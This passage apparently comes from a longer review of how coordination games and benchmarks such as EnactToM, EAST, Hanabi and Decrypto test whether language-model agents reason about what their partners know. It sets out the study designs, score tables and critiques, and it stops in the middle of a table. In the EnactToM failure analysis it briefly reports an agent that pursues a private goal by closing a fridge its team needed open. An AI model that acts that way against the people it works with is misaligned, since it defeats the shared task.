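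Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, find a similar contrast in networks where people pool information with everyone within a certain distance and then have to act together with their immediate neighbours. If the action requires enough confidence, nobody on a line takes the risk, however much each person knows, but people on a grid can succeed in acting together. Each of two neighbours on a line always has one signal that the other lacks, which leaves the same kind of uncertainty as the last email. Neighbours on a grid differ by many signals, which are predictable in aggregate.

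The electronic mail game is a poor test of theory of mind because staying is the right answer at every depth of beliefs about beliefs. Proving this takes deep reasoning, but an agent can choose to stay without it, just as an agent can choose to lie without modeling the other player in a game where lying is always best.

### What people do with nested knowledge

Rubinstein's argument assumes that players reason through the whole chain and expect each other to do the same. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker examined what people do instead. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

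The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes a game in which participants played butchers and bakers. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would do so only if the price was high enough. The researchers varied what the baker knew about the butcher's knowledge. With private knowledge, a messenger told only the baker about the price. There were two conditions with shared knowledge. In the first, the baker also knew that the butcher had heard the price. In the second, the baker knew in addition that the butcher knew that the baker had heard it. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

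In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15% of people cooperated with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science gives roughly 10%, just under half and 90%. Both accounts give a single figure for the two kinds of shared knowledge, which suggests that the extra layer made little difference. Cooperation rose sharply when people learned that the butcher knew the price, and again when the loudspeaker made the price common knowledge.

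De Freitas, Pinker and colleagues point out that experiments like the one with the loudspeaker do not prove that people reasoned about everyone's knowledge of everyone's knowledge, because a public event could trigger the urge to coordinate directly. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm together by the full moon without thinking about each other's beliefs.

De Freitas and colleagues asked people directly about nested beliefs. In one story, two neighbours see a car crash in each other's presence. Participants' confidence that characters in such stories knew about the event averaged 87.7%, compared with 76.2% for beliefs with two embeddings and 72.5% for beliefs with six. Confidence in deep beliefs was much lower when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. People evidently connect public events with nested beliefs, but they can hardly have worked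 through six layers one at a time with so little loss of confidence. De Freitas and colleagues propose that people track a few layers and otherwise rely on a sense that something is "out there". An agent in a game can therefore respond to a public announcement without working through any layers.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) introduces a game in which two colleagues take buses that arrive ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting in the canteen. Both going to their offices is almost as good. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both receive a heavy penalty. Anyone who goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later also receives a heavy penalty.

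Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to worry that their colleague will arrive at 9:00 and go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are early enough, but their colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and be worried about a 9:00 arrival. Each ten minutes earlier adds another layer of beliefs about beliefs, and no arrival time is early enough to remove the problem. If both players follow the same strategy, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by always going to the office.

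Almost nobody found the safe strategy, which was always to go to the office. Players started with $10 and would have kept $9.80 if both had followed it. The 680 players recruited online kept $2.36 on average. Across these players and 122 students, people chose the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50, and they did not learn the safe strategy with experience. When asked afterwards what time would be safe if they could agree on one in advance, fewer than 4% said there was no such time. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00.

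Bolander and colleagues consider two explanations: people may be unable to keep taking each other's perspective, or they may not expect their colleague to do so. The answers about agreeing in advance favour the first explanation, since an agreement would remove doubts about how the colleague reasons. But going to the canteen was not necessarily a mistake. If a player arrived at 8:40, their colleague had arrived at either 8:30 or 8:50. Colleagues who arrived at 8:30 almost always chose the canteen, and those who arrived at 8:50 chose it half the time, so the canteen matched the colleague's choice roughly 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the office.

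In a test, a language model that always chose the office would seem to have reasoned perfectly, but it would do badly with real people. One that understood them would choose the canteen. The right move depends on how many steps of reasoning the partner takes. This is the idea behind level-k players, who assume that their opponent reasons one level less deeply than they do.

### How EnactToM builds a task

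EnactToM puts two to four agents in a simulated house. In one task, the agents must put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows which cabinet but cannot enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows where the frame is but cannot enter the room it is in. Agent 2 can fetch the frame but knows neither fact. Each agent can send one message.

A coding agent writes these tasks, beginning with a formal goal that combines physical facts, such as the frame being on cabinet 43, with nested $K$ formulas about who should know what. It then writes a vague description for everyone and a set of secrets for each agent. Secrets can contain facts and restrictions but not advice on how to coordinate. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed this rule, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because some secrets now included instructions on whom to ask and what to pass on.

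Each task must then pass several checks. A program counts the nested $K$s in the goal and rejects the task if they don't match the requested depth, which is between one and three. Two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, independently score the task on eight criteria, such as whether every agent is necessary and whether the secrets reveal the strategy. Finally, agents attempt the task with every secret revealed to everyone. The task is rejected if they still fail, because the cause must be something other than missing information, such as an object they can't reach. Without this trial run, 51% of the tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

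The trial run is the most convincing part of the design, since it suggests that the hard part of the remaining tasks is getting information to the right place. It does not show whether the agents have to think about each other's knowledge to do this.

### Scores on the two splits

Juneja and colleagues compare a standard split with a hard one. A model's functional score is the percentage of runs that end with all the physical facts in place. Its literal score comes from questions at the end of each run, such as what agent 2 would report about whether a cabinet is open. The table gives percentages averaged over single runs.

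| Model | Standard: functional | Standard: literal | Hard: functional | Hard: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash (version not given) | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini-Pro (version not given) | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 (2025) | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026)* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026)* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
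| DeepSeek v3.2 (2025)* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

*Some runs are missing, and Juneja and colleagues count them as failures.

The main result uses a stricter measure, which is success in all three of a model's attempts at a task. No model achieved this on any task in the hard split. The researchers conclude that models can often report what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

On the hard split, the gap between literal and functional scores was large for every model. But on the standard split, five of the seven models had literal scores no higher than their functional ones, and both Gemini models acted correctly more often than they answered correctly. Every model also had a higher literal score on the hard split than on the standard one, so the harder tasks did not come with harder questions. This is possibly because a model can answer some questions correctly by giving the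 real state of the cabinet and assuming that its partner knows it too.

The results also cover only some of the 150 tasks in each split. The percentages and margins of error fit a subset of 40, with 22 cooperative tasks and 18 in which agents also have private goals. Zero successes out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. A task counts as a success only if the model completes it three times in a row, so a model that rarely completes a single run is likely to score zero. Gemini-Pro completed 8 of its 120 runs on the hard split, but each was on a different task, so none of those tasks counted.

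The selection of tasks matters even more. The coding agent works from examples of earlier tasks. For the hard split, 90% of these examples were tasks that at least some of the target models (GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model and DeepSeek v3.2) had failed, compared with 80% for the standard split. The pipeline also normally accepts a new task only if a target model fails it with the secrets hidden. A very low score therefore partly reflects this selection and is weak evidence of how often these models would fail in ordinary teamwork. The difficulty does carry over to other models, since o3 and the two Gemini models were not in the target group and did no better.

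### Why the teams failed

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to failures of coordination, which they sort into five types:

- **Withholding information (7 runs).** In the picture-frame task, agent 0 spent 15 turns on other jobs before naming the cabinet. By then agent 1 had guessed the wrong one, and agent 2 had put the frame on it.
- **Breaking a chain of knowledge (8 runs).** An agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who were supposed to know.
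- **Wasting messages (4 runs).** An agent that could reach only one teammate used its message to mention a chest, and left out the table that the team needed to find.
- **Ignoring a partner's limits.** An agent twice asked a teammate to put a bowl in a kitchen that the teammate could not enter.
- **Mishandling private goals.** An agent whose private goal was a closed fridge announced that it would close the one its team needed open, and then did so.

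The first example convincingly shows a failure to consider what others don't know. Some of the other examples are less clear. The fridge was open, as the physical goal required, so the agent's silence about it cannot by itself explain why the run failed. The agent that closed the other fridge may have understood its teammates but preferred its own goal, and it may have been open about its plan because it was trained to be honest.

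### Does the depth check prove that depth is needed?

The $K$ formulas have no effect on whether a run succeeds. Juneja and colleagues give an example in which the goal is for a bowl to be on a table, for a cabinet to be open, and for agent 0 to know that agent 1 knows about the bowl. The knowledge condition has a depth of two. But agent 1 is in the room with the bowl and can put it on the table while another agent opens the cabinet. The team would then succeed without anyone sending a message or thinking about what anyone knows.

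The judging models check that a task is still non-trivial once the $K$ formulas are removed. This guards against the worst cases but doesn't ensure that the remaining task needs reasoning at the stated depth. For example, the picture-frame task has a depth of three, which implies second-order reasoning, but agents 0 and 1 need only recognise that agent 2 lacks what they know and tell it. That is first-order reasoning at most. More than a third of the 300 tasks have a depth of one, which by Juneja and colleagues' own definition involves no reasoning about other minds.

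They also checked 50 tasks by hand and judged the depth valid in 49. In those 49, the agent named first in the formula could not see the relevant fact and had to learn about it from others. This check supports the validity of the questions asked at the end of a run, but not the claim that success depends on the answers. In 16 of the 49, a single direct message was enough to tell the first-named agent what it needed to know. For example, if agent 1 tells agent 0 that the bowl is on the table, agent 0 learns both that it is there and that agent 1 knows.

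A stronger check would apply the matched-pair test to one player's belief about what another knows. Suppose Carla needs a key that has moved, and Ben knows where it is. Ben will tell her unless he thinks she already knows. Ana can pay to send Ben a message saying that Carla doesn't know. She should pay in the version where Ben wrongly thinks Carla knows, but not in the version where he is already aware that she doesn't. Neither Carla's nor Ben's knowledge of the key's location changes between versions. Only Ben's belief about Carla differs, so Ana needs second-order reasoning or a shortcut that produces the same choices.

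### How depth collapses into a shallow rule

Such shortcuts can be simple. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse an older relative of Rubinstein's problem, in which generals must attack together but their messages may be lost. In a known solution that works with high probability, one general picks a random number and attaches it to outgoing messages. Every general keeps a counter that rises as news from the others arrives, and attacks only if the counter has reached that number. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that each step of the counter corresponds to another layer of "everyone knows that everyone knows". A program can therefore act on knowledge nested fifty layers deep by tracking one integer.

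For language-model agents, the more obvious shortcut is to repeat everything to everyone. If Ana can announce where the key is without penalty, she has no reason to wonder what Ben thinks Carla knows. When everyone can see everyone else hear the announcement, the key's location becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on to any depth.

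EnactToM mainly uses message limits to stop agents from succeeding by announcing everything they know. Every task limits how many messages an agent can send, and 57.3% of tasks also restrict who can contact whom. In one example, four agents stand in a line, and each can contact only its neighbours and send only one message. An agent that announces its secrets straight away has no message left to pass on what it hears later, so each agent has to work out what its neighbours will need and when.

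The defence is incomplete because the limit is on the number of messages rather than their length, so an agent can put all its private information into one. In the picture-frame task, agents 0 and 1 could have followed the rule "send everything you know to agent 2 on your first turn", and agent 2 would have had all it needed. The models can fairly be criticised for failing to do even that, but a team that succeeded this way would not have shown second-order reasoning. A designer could rule out this strategy by penalising every word or, as in the word game Decrypto, by letting an opponent benefit from whatever the message reveals.

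## How do coordination games test whether an agent tracks what its partner knows?

EnactToM limits messages, but a coordination game can also forbid them. Each player then has to predict what the other will choose, knowing that the other faces the same problem.

### Schelling points

Suppose two people each pick a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they pick the same one. If they picked at random, they would win 1% of the time. People do better because they often settle on 1, 50 or 100, according to *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026).

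These numbers are Schelling points, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is an option that players who cannot communicate choose because each expects the other to find it obvious. It may be the largest, smallest or middle option, or one unlike everything else on the list.

These reasons can conflict. In an experiment in Nottingham, people had to pick the same place as their partner from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Ontario is the only one in Canada, but Florida was the most popular choice by a large margin.

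In both examples the players know the same things. To test whether an agent tracks its partner's knowledge, a designer must make the obvious choice depend on that knowledge.

### A tailor and a surgeon choose a word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) presents a game of this kind, designed at Google and called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST). Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, shuffled separately. They win only if they choose the same word. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*.

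In the symmetric condition, each player knows the other's profession and knows that the other knows theirs. *Fabric* suits the tailor and *scalpel* suits the surgeon, but the players have no reason to favour one profession over the other. *Stitches* is the only word connected with both, so it is the expected choice.

In the asymmetric condition, the tailor knows that his partner is a surgeon, but she does not know what he does. She therefore cannot look for a word that suits them both. She knows that he knows her profession, so her best choice is the word most typical of it, *scalpel*. The tailor should anticipate this and choose *scalpel* too, although *fabric* and *stitches* are closer to his own work.

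In the zero-knowledge condition, neither player knows the other's profession, and both know this. The surgeon has no reason to expect her partner to think of surgery, and the same goes for the tailor and sewing. Rocca and colleagues therefore expect both to choose *bicycle*, a common word unrelated to either profession.

A model can pass the symmetric condition by choosing a word that fits both professions, without considering what anyone knows. Passing all three conditions by habit is much harder, because two of the comparisons between them are close to the matched pairs described earlier. In both the symmetric and asymmetric conditions, the tailor knows that his partner is a surgeon. Only her knowledge of his profession differs, and his expected word changes from *stitches* to *scalpel*. In both the asymmetric and zero-knowledge conditions, the surgeon doesn't know her partner's profession.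 Her expected word changes from *scalpel* to *bicycle* because he no longer knows hers. A pair that always chose the word fitting both professions would pass only the symmetric condition, and a pair whose members always chose the word for their own profession would pass none.

A program could pass every test, as in Ackerman's game, but here it would need a separate rule for each combination of who knows whom.

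### What the models chose

Rocca and colleagues used ten scenarios, three conditions and three prompts. One prompt asked only for a word, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked the model to reason about what each player knew. This made 90 games per model, or 1,260 across 14 models. The strongest model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, released by Google in 2026. The others were the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, eight of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models, and versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often pairs matched on the expected word.

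| Condition | Expected word in the example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | *stitches* | Nearly 100% | Below 50% |
| Asymmetric | *scalpel* | Nearly 100% | About 20–30% |
| Zero knowledge | *bicycle* | Struggled unless the prompt asked about each player's knowledge | About 10–30% with that prompt, almost none otherwise |

Two players choosing at random would match on the expected word one time in sixteen, or about 6%. The rate in the asymmetric condition was 20–30%, but habit could produce a similar result. The surgeon's expected word is the one for her own profession, so if she always chose it out of habit and the tailor chose at random, they would match on it 25% of the time. Most failures in this condition came from the tailor's side, where the model chose *fabric* or *stitches*.

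Pairs also matched on words that Rocca and colleagues did not expect, such as *scalpel* in the symmetric condition, which the researchers count separately as accidental matches. Accidental matches were common in the asymmetric condition. Asking for reasoning tended to make them rarer but only sometimes made expected matches more common, which suggests that some matches in the direct answers came from shared associations.

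Gemini 3.1 Pro also classified the errors in the models' written reasoning. In the asymmetric condition, models most often ignored or misstated what the partner knew. One tailor wrote that the surgeon knew his profession, although the prompt said the opposite. Under zero knowledge, the most common error was to treat the word for one's own profession as obvious to everyone. In the symmetric condition, some models made strained associations or invented goals. One tailor decided that *scalpel* and *stitches* were too obvious and chose *fabric*, reasoning that surgeons work with tissues. In many other games, the models tracked both players' knowledge correctly and still failed to match, which is another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

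### Is the expected word the only good choice?

The prompt requires only that both players choose the same word, and any of the four will do. A pair would win every game by always choosing the odd one out, or by always choosing the alphabetically first word, which is the neutral word in six of the ten scenarios. Neither rule involves the partner's knowledge, and Rocca and colleagues would count most of the resulting matches as accidental. Shuffling the lists defeats only the rule of choosing the first word listed.

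EAST is therefore a belief-critical task only if the partner's choice depends on what the partner knows. If the partner always picks the odd one out, the best reply is the same in every condition. Researchers could detect fixed rules like this by checking whether a pair's choices change between conditions.

The case for *bicycle* under zero knowledge is weaker than the case for the other expected words. *Bicycle* is the odd one out, but *stitches* also stands out as the central word because it goes with both *fabric* and *scalpel*. Both players can see this from the list without knowing anyone's profession. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, so nobody knows which word most pairs would find more obvious.

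This ambiguity does little to explain the low scores, because in nearly all failures under zero knowledge, at least one player chose the word for its own profession. It matters more for interpreting the successes. One model first reasoned correctly that its partner could not know its profession, but then chose *bicycle* because it was the only word that did not belong to a pair, which would have led to the same answer in any condition.

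The asymmetric prompts also have a small gap. Rocca and colleagues intend it to be common knowledge who knows what, but the surgeon learns from her prompt only that she does not know her partner's profession and that he knows hers. She doesn't learn whether he is aware of her ignorance. If she suspects he isn't, she may expect him to choose *stitches*.

### One model as author, judge and player

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, judged the reasoning and ranked first. Its judgments could not have raised its match rate, which depends only on whether two players choose the same word. Writing the scenarios might have helped, because the expected words depend on which word it considered most typical of each profession. For a dentist and a construction worker, it treated *cavity* as the dentist's word and *drill* as the shared one. Another model might reasonably associate a dentist with *drill*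 first. If two copies of that model both chose *drill* in the asymmetric condition, their match would count as accidental.

The findings about why models failed depend partly on Gemini's judgments. One category of error covers associations that are "very plausible" but differ from the intended ones, so Gemini can label a player's reasoning a fallacy merely because it disagrees about which words are related. The researchers annotated ten examples themselves to guide Gemini and say its annotations looked reliable, but they have not yet measured how often it agrees with people or other models. This is a particular concern for their finding that only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B reasoned coherently throughout, because both are Google models, like the judge.

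There are also few scenarios. Each combination of model, condition and prompt has ten games, and two of the ten scenarios are nearly the same, with *stitch* and *cloud* replacing *stitches* and *bicycle*. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model tested, so its lead could reflect its ability, the fact that it wrote the scenarios, or both. Having another developer's model write new scenarios, and testing several frontier models on both sets, would help separate these explanations.

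### When copies share a habit

EAST paired each model only with a copy of itself, an arrangement known as self-play. This gives models an advantage that people lack, because if a model tends to say "Paris" when asked for a city, two copies will match on Paris without either considering the other.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with open questions, such as naming a city or a letter. Some players only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another player, and some were rewarded for differing. When any valid answer was enough, each of the 16 language models agreed with its own copies more often than people agreed with each other. With a reward for matching, copies agreed 72% of the time on average and people 31%. With a reward for differing, copies agreed 27% of the time and people 4%.

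Agreement rose when the game rewarded matching and fell when it rewarded differing, so habit does not fully explain the results. The models' written reasoning also often contained the right strategy. But telling a model that it faced an identical copy, or another person, mostly changed what it wrote about its partner and had little effect on the outcomes. Pairs of different models agreed less often under all three sets of instructions, as one would expect if shared habits partly explained the agreement.

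Aharon and colleagues asked models similar questions, using multiple-choice lists from experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their index is 1 when players choose at random and rises as more players pick the same options. The table compares results when players choose freely with results when they try to match a partner.

| Players | Amsterdam, free choice | Amsterdam, trying to match | Nottingham, free choice | Nottingham, trying to match |
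|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 70B (2024) | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen 2 and 2.5 72B (2024) | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The Llama models matched more often than people, but most of their agreement was there before anyone asked them to match. Trying to match raised people's index by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, compared with at most 0.29 for either family of models. This increase is better evidence of thinking about a partner than the final score. More reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, which often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a shuffled list.

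A high score at matching words, in EAST or in the word-matching game discussed later, should therefore be compared with scores from cross-play, in which different agents play together.

### What a hint means in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi has become the standard setting for this comparison. Two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card added to a stack earns a point, for a maximum of 25. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives.

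Suppose the team has played only the red 1, and Ana tells Ben that one of his cards is red. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. If Ben can see no other red cards, his card is one of nine: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a 5. Only a 2 can go on the stack, so if Ben knows only that the card is red, playing it has a 22% chance of success. But Ana can see the card, and hints are scarce. She would have little reason to mention a red 4 now, so she probably wants him to play the card. Ana should give the hint only if she expects Ben to read it this way.

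*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses this difference to measure conventions, regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. The paper calculates the exact chance that a play will fail, given the hints and the visible cards. Players who share conventions succeed more often than the calculation predicts.

Ben can also get the right answer by following a fixed rule. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a program that treats every hint as an intention. It plays an indicated card that might fit, and otherwise discards one that might be useless. The program would play Ben's red card without considering what Ana can see or why she spoke. Human players have written down similar shared rules, and the language-model agents in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) received a set of them in their prompts.

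### How well language models play

*LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in five-player games, with 30 to 50 games for each model. Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down its actual interpretation. A language model then scored how closely that interpretation matched the hinter's reason (the "first-order" score) and the hinter's prediction (the "second-order" score).

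DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, played best, averaging the equivalent of 7.5 points out of 25. It scored 87 out of 100 on the first-order measure and 68 on the second-order measure. Across the models, game scores correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's hints matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret one's own.

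The correlations are weak support for that, because generally stronger models could be better at both the game and the questions. Some models also don't fit the pattern. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B had almost the same first-order score, about 82, and Llama had the higher second-order score, but Qwen scored more than three times as many points in the game. Since all five players were copies of one model, a hint's reason and its interpretation could also agree because both came from the same tendencies.

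Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five players, with ten games at each team size. The best reasoning models, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Experienced people score roughly 18 to 23, and the best specialised programs score more than 23. DeepSeek R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games, compared with 6 on an earlier benchmark, so scores evidently depend heavily on how researchers set up the game.

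The set-up also determines how much a model has to work out about its teammates. Even the simplest prompt listed what each teammate knew about their own cards, because the models gave redundant hints without that list. In a harder version, four of the best models had to infer this knowledge themselves and carry their notes from turn to turn. o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than when the game software supplied the deductions, Grok-3-mini 2.1 lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 lower each. These losses are more relevant to theory of mind than the overall scores, but not all of the loss comes from misjudging teammates, because the models also had to keep track of their own cards.

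### Convention lock-in

Self-play scores can be misleading for programs that learn Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) compares several of these programs in two-player games, using average scores out of 25.

| Training method | With a copy of itself | With an agent from another run of the same method | With agents trained by other methods |
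|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.15 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 11.84 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.10 | 23.76 | 4.44 |
| BEACON | 24.21 | 24.18 | 13.47 |

Two runs of SAD that differ only in their random starting point each produce a nearly perfect player, but the two players average 2.52 together. Their conventions may conflict, since one pair may come to use a certain hint during training to mean "play this now" while another uses it to mean "be careful". Mirakhor uses the term "convention lock-in" for cases where agents learn from a fixed set of recorded games and then cannot adapt to partners with other conventions. The agents that produced his expert-level recordings had the same problem, averaging 22.96 with copies of themselves and 1.78 with each other.

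The off-belief learning results show that cross-play scores depend on which partners the test includes. This method trains agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions, and agents from separate runs work together almost perfectly, but they score 4.44 with agents trained by other methods. BEACON, Mirakhor's own method, trains an agent against several conventions found in recorded games and does better with unfamiliar agents. Thirty people new to Hanabi averaged 17.48 points with BEACON, 17.02 with off-belief learning and 2.14 with SAD.

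A good cross-play score does not prove that an agent models its partner. Other-Play raises these scores mainly by stopping agents from settling on arbitrary choices that a stranger could not guess, which helps whatever the partner believes.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Cross-play tests of language models include the Decrypto experiments covered in the next section and a small Hanabi test by Ramesh and colleagues, who put one Grok-3-mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents. In self-play, Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these averages, without the collapse seen in SAD. The two models may have learned similar conventions from human writing, or they may have relied mostly on the literal content of hints, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Testing one pair of models is not enough to tell which explanation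 is right.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found worse results in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026), using a game small enough to show what went wrong. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

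Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. The light is worth 10 points if Bob reads it as Alice intends, but nothing in the game settles whether "on" means cat or dog. If $q$ is the probability that they share a code and Bob guesses accordingly, signalling earns on average

$$10q-10(1-q)=20q-10,$$

which is more than 5 only if $q$ is above 75%. Without an agreed code, $q$ is about one half and signalling earns nothing on average, so Alice should pay to remove the wall.

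Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, which worked well when it played with copies of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, it noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code but signalled anyway. GPT-5.2 decided that the "natural convention" was "on" for dog and guessed wrong. Several pairs of different models averaged well below the guaranteed 5 points. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

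Hayler and colleagues also told models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent sense of which code is natural could have used this to earn the full 10 points. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which told Bob nothing. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

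Language models failed in similar ways when they played a reduced version of Hanabi. The player receiving a hint often assumed that it should play every card the hint identified, but the player giving the hint had not assumed this. Hayler and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot distinguish poor reasoning about a partner from a failure to notice that no convention exists.

One remedy, a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, made the models consistently remove the wall. But a model can follow that instruction without considering what its partner believes. The instruction made models keep choosing the safe option even in games where partners could have established a convention as they played.

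## What happens when a message must inform a teammate but not an eavesdropper?

A Hanabi player loses nothing by making a hint easy to understand. The board game Decrypto adds an opponent who reads every message, so a player has to judge how a teammate and an opponent, who know different things, will interpret the same words. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns a three-player version of the game into a test for language models. Its results date from June 2025 and cover models from 2024 and early 2025.

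### One turn of the game

Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve never sees. Each turn, Alice gets a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4, and no code repeats within a game. She gives one hint for each digit, in order, and each hint must refer to the meaning of the keyword with that number. Bob and Eve separately guess the code from the hints, and then everyone sees the code and both guesses.

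A wrong guess by Bob counts as a miscommunication, and a right guess by Eve counts as an interception. Alice and Bob lose after two miscommunications or two interceptions, and win if they last eight turns.

In an example from Lupu and colleagues, the code on the third turn is 2-3-4, and Alice's hints are *bass*, *Zeus* and *takeoff*. Eve can sort the earlier hints by digit because she has seen the earlier codes:

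| Digit | Keyword (hidden from Eve) | Earlier hints | Hint this turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *star* | *sun*, *fame* | |
| 2 | *jazz* | *tempo* | *bass* |
| 3 | *thunder* | *lightning* | *Zeus* |
| 4 | *plane* | *wing*, *turbulence* | *takeoff* |

Bob matches the hints to the keywords and guesses correctly. Eve can group *Zeus* with *lightning*, and *takeoff* with *wing* and *turbulence*, which cuts the 22 unused codes to two, 1-3-4 and 2-3-4. *Tempo* should point her to 2-3-4, but in the example she guesses 1-3-4.

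On the next turn the code is 4-1-3, and Alice tries *two*, *clone* and *AC/DC*. Each hint relies on her guess about what Bob knows. A geometric plane has two dimensions. Users of GitHub, a code-sharing website, often "star" or "clone" a project. AC/DC is a rock band whose song "Thunderstruck" opens with chants of "thunder".

### Why Bob has to think about Eve

*AC/DC* is an ambiguous clue for Bob, because a band could also be a hint for *jazz*. The rational speech act model, introduced by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, is a way to work out what he should guess. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who considers only which meanings fit the words. The speaker chooses words with that listener in mind. The real listener then uses Bayes' rule to weigh each possible meaning by how likely the speaker was to choose those words to convey it.

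Lupu and colleagues add Eve to the model. Write $m$ for a code and $u$ for a set of hints. $P_{\text{Lit}}(m\mid u)$ is the probability that the literal listener gives to the code, and $P_{\text{Eve}}(m\mid u)$ is the chance, in Alice's view, that Eve guesses it. If all unused codes are equally likely and Alice has equally good hints available for each, then

$$P_{\text{Bob}}(m\mid u)\;\propto\;P_{\text{Lit}}(m\mid u)^{\lambda\beta}\,\bigl(1-P_{\text{Eve}}(m\mid u)\bigr)^{\lambda\varepsilon}.$$

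The weights $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ run from 0 to 1 and represent how much a miscommunication and an interception, respectively, would hurt on this turn. With a higher $\lambda$, Alice chooses the best hints more reliably.

For example, suppose everyone has worked out that the first two digits are 4 and 1, so the code is either 4-1-2 (*jazz*) or 4-1-3 (*thunder*). *AC/DC* fits both keywords, so the literal listener gives each code a probability of 0.5. In this example, $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ are all 1. Alice might expect Eve to think of a band and group *AC/DC* with *tempo* and *bass*, or to think of electric current and group it with *lightning* and *Zeus*.

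| What Alice expects of Eve | Weight for 4-1-2 | Weight for 4-1-3 | Bob's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
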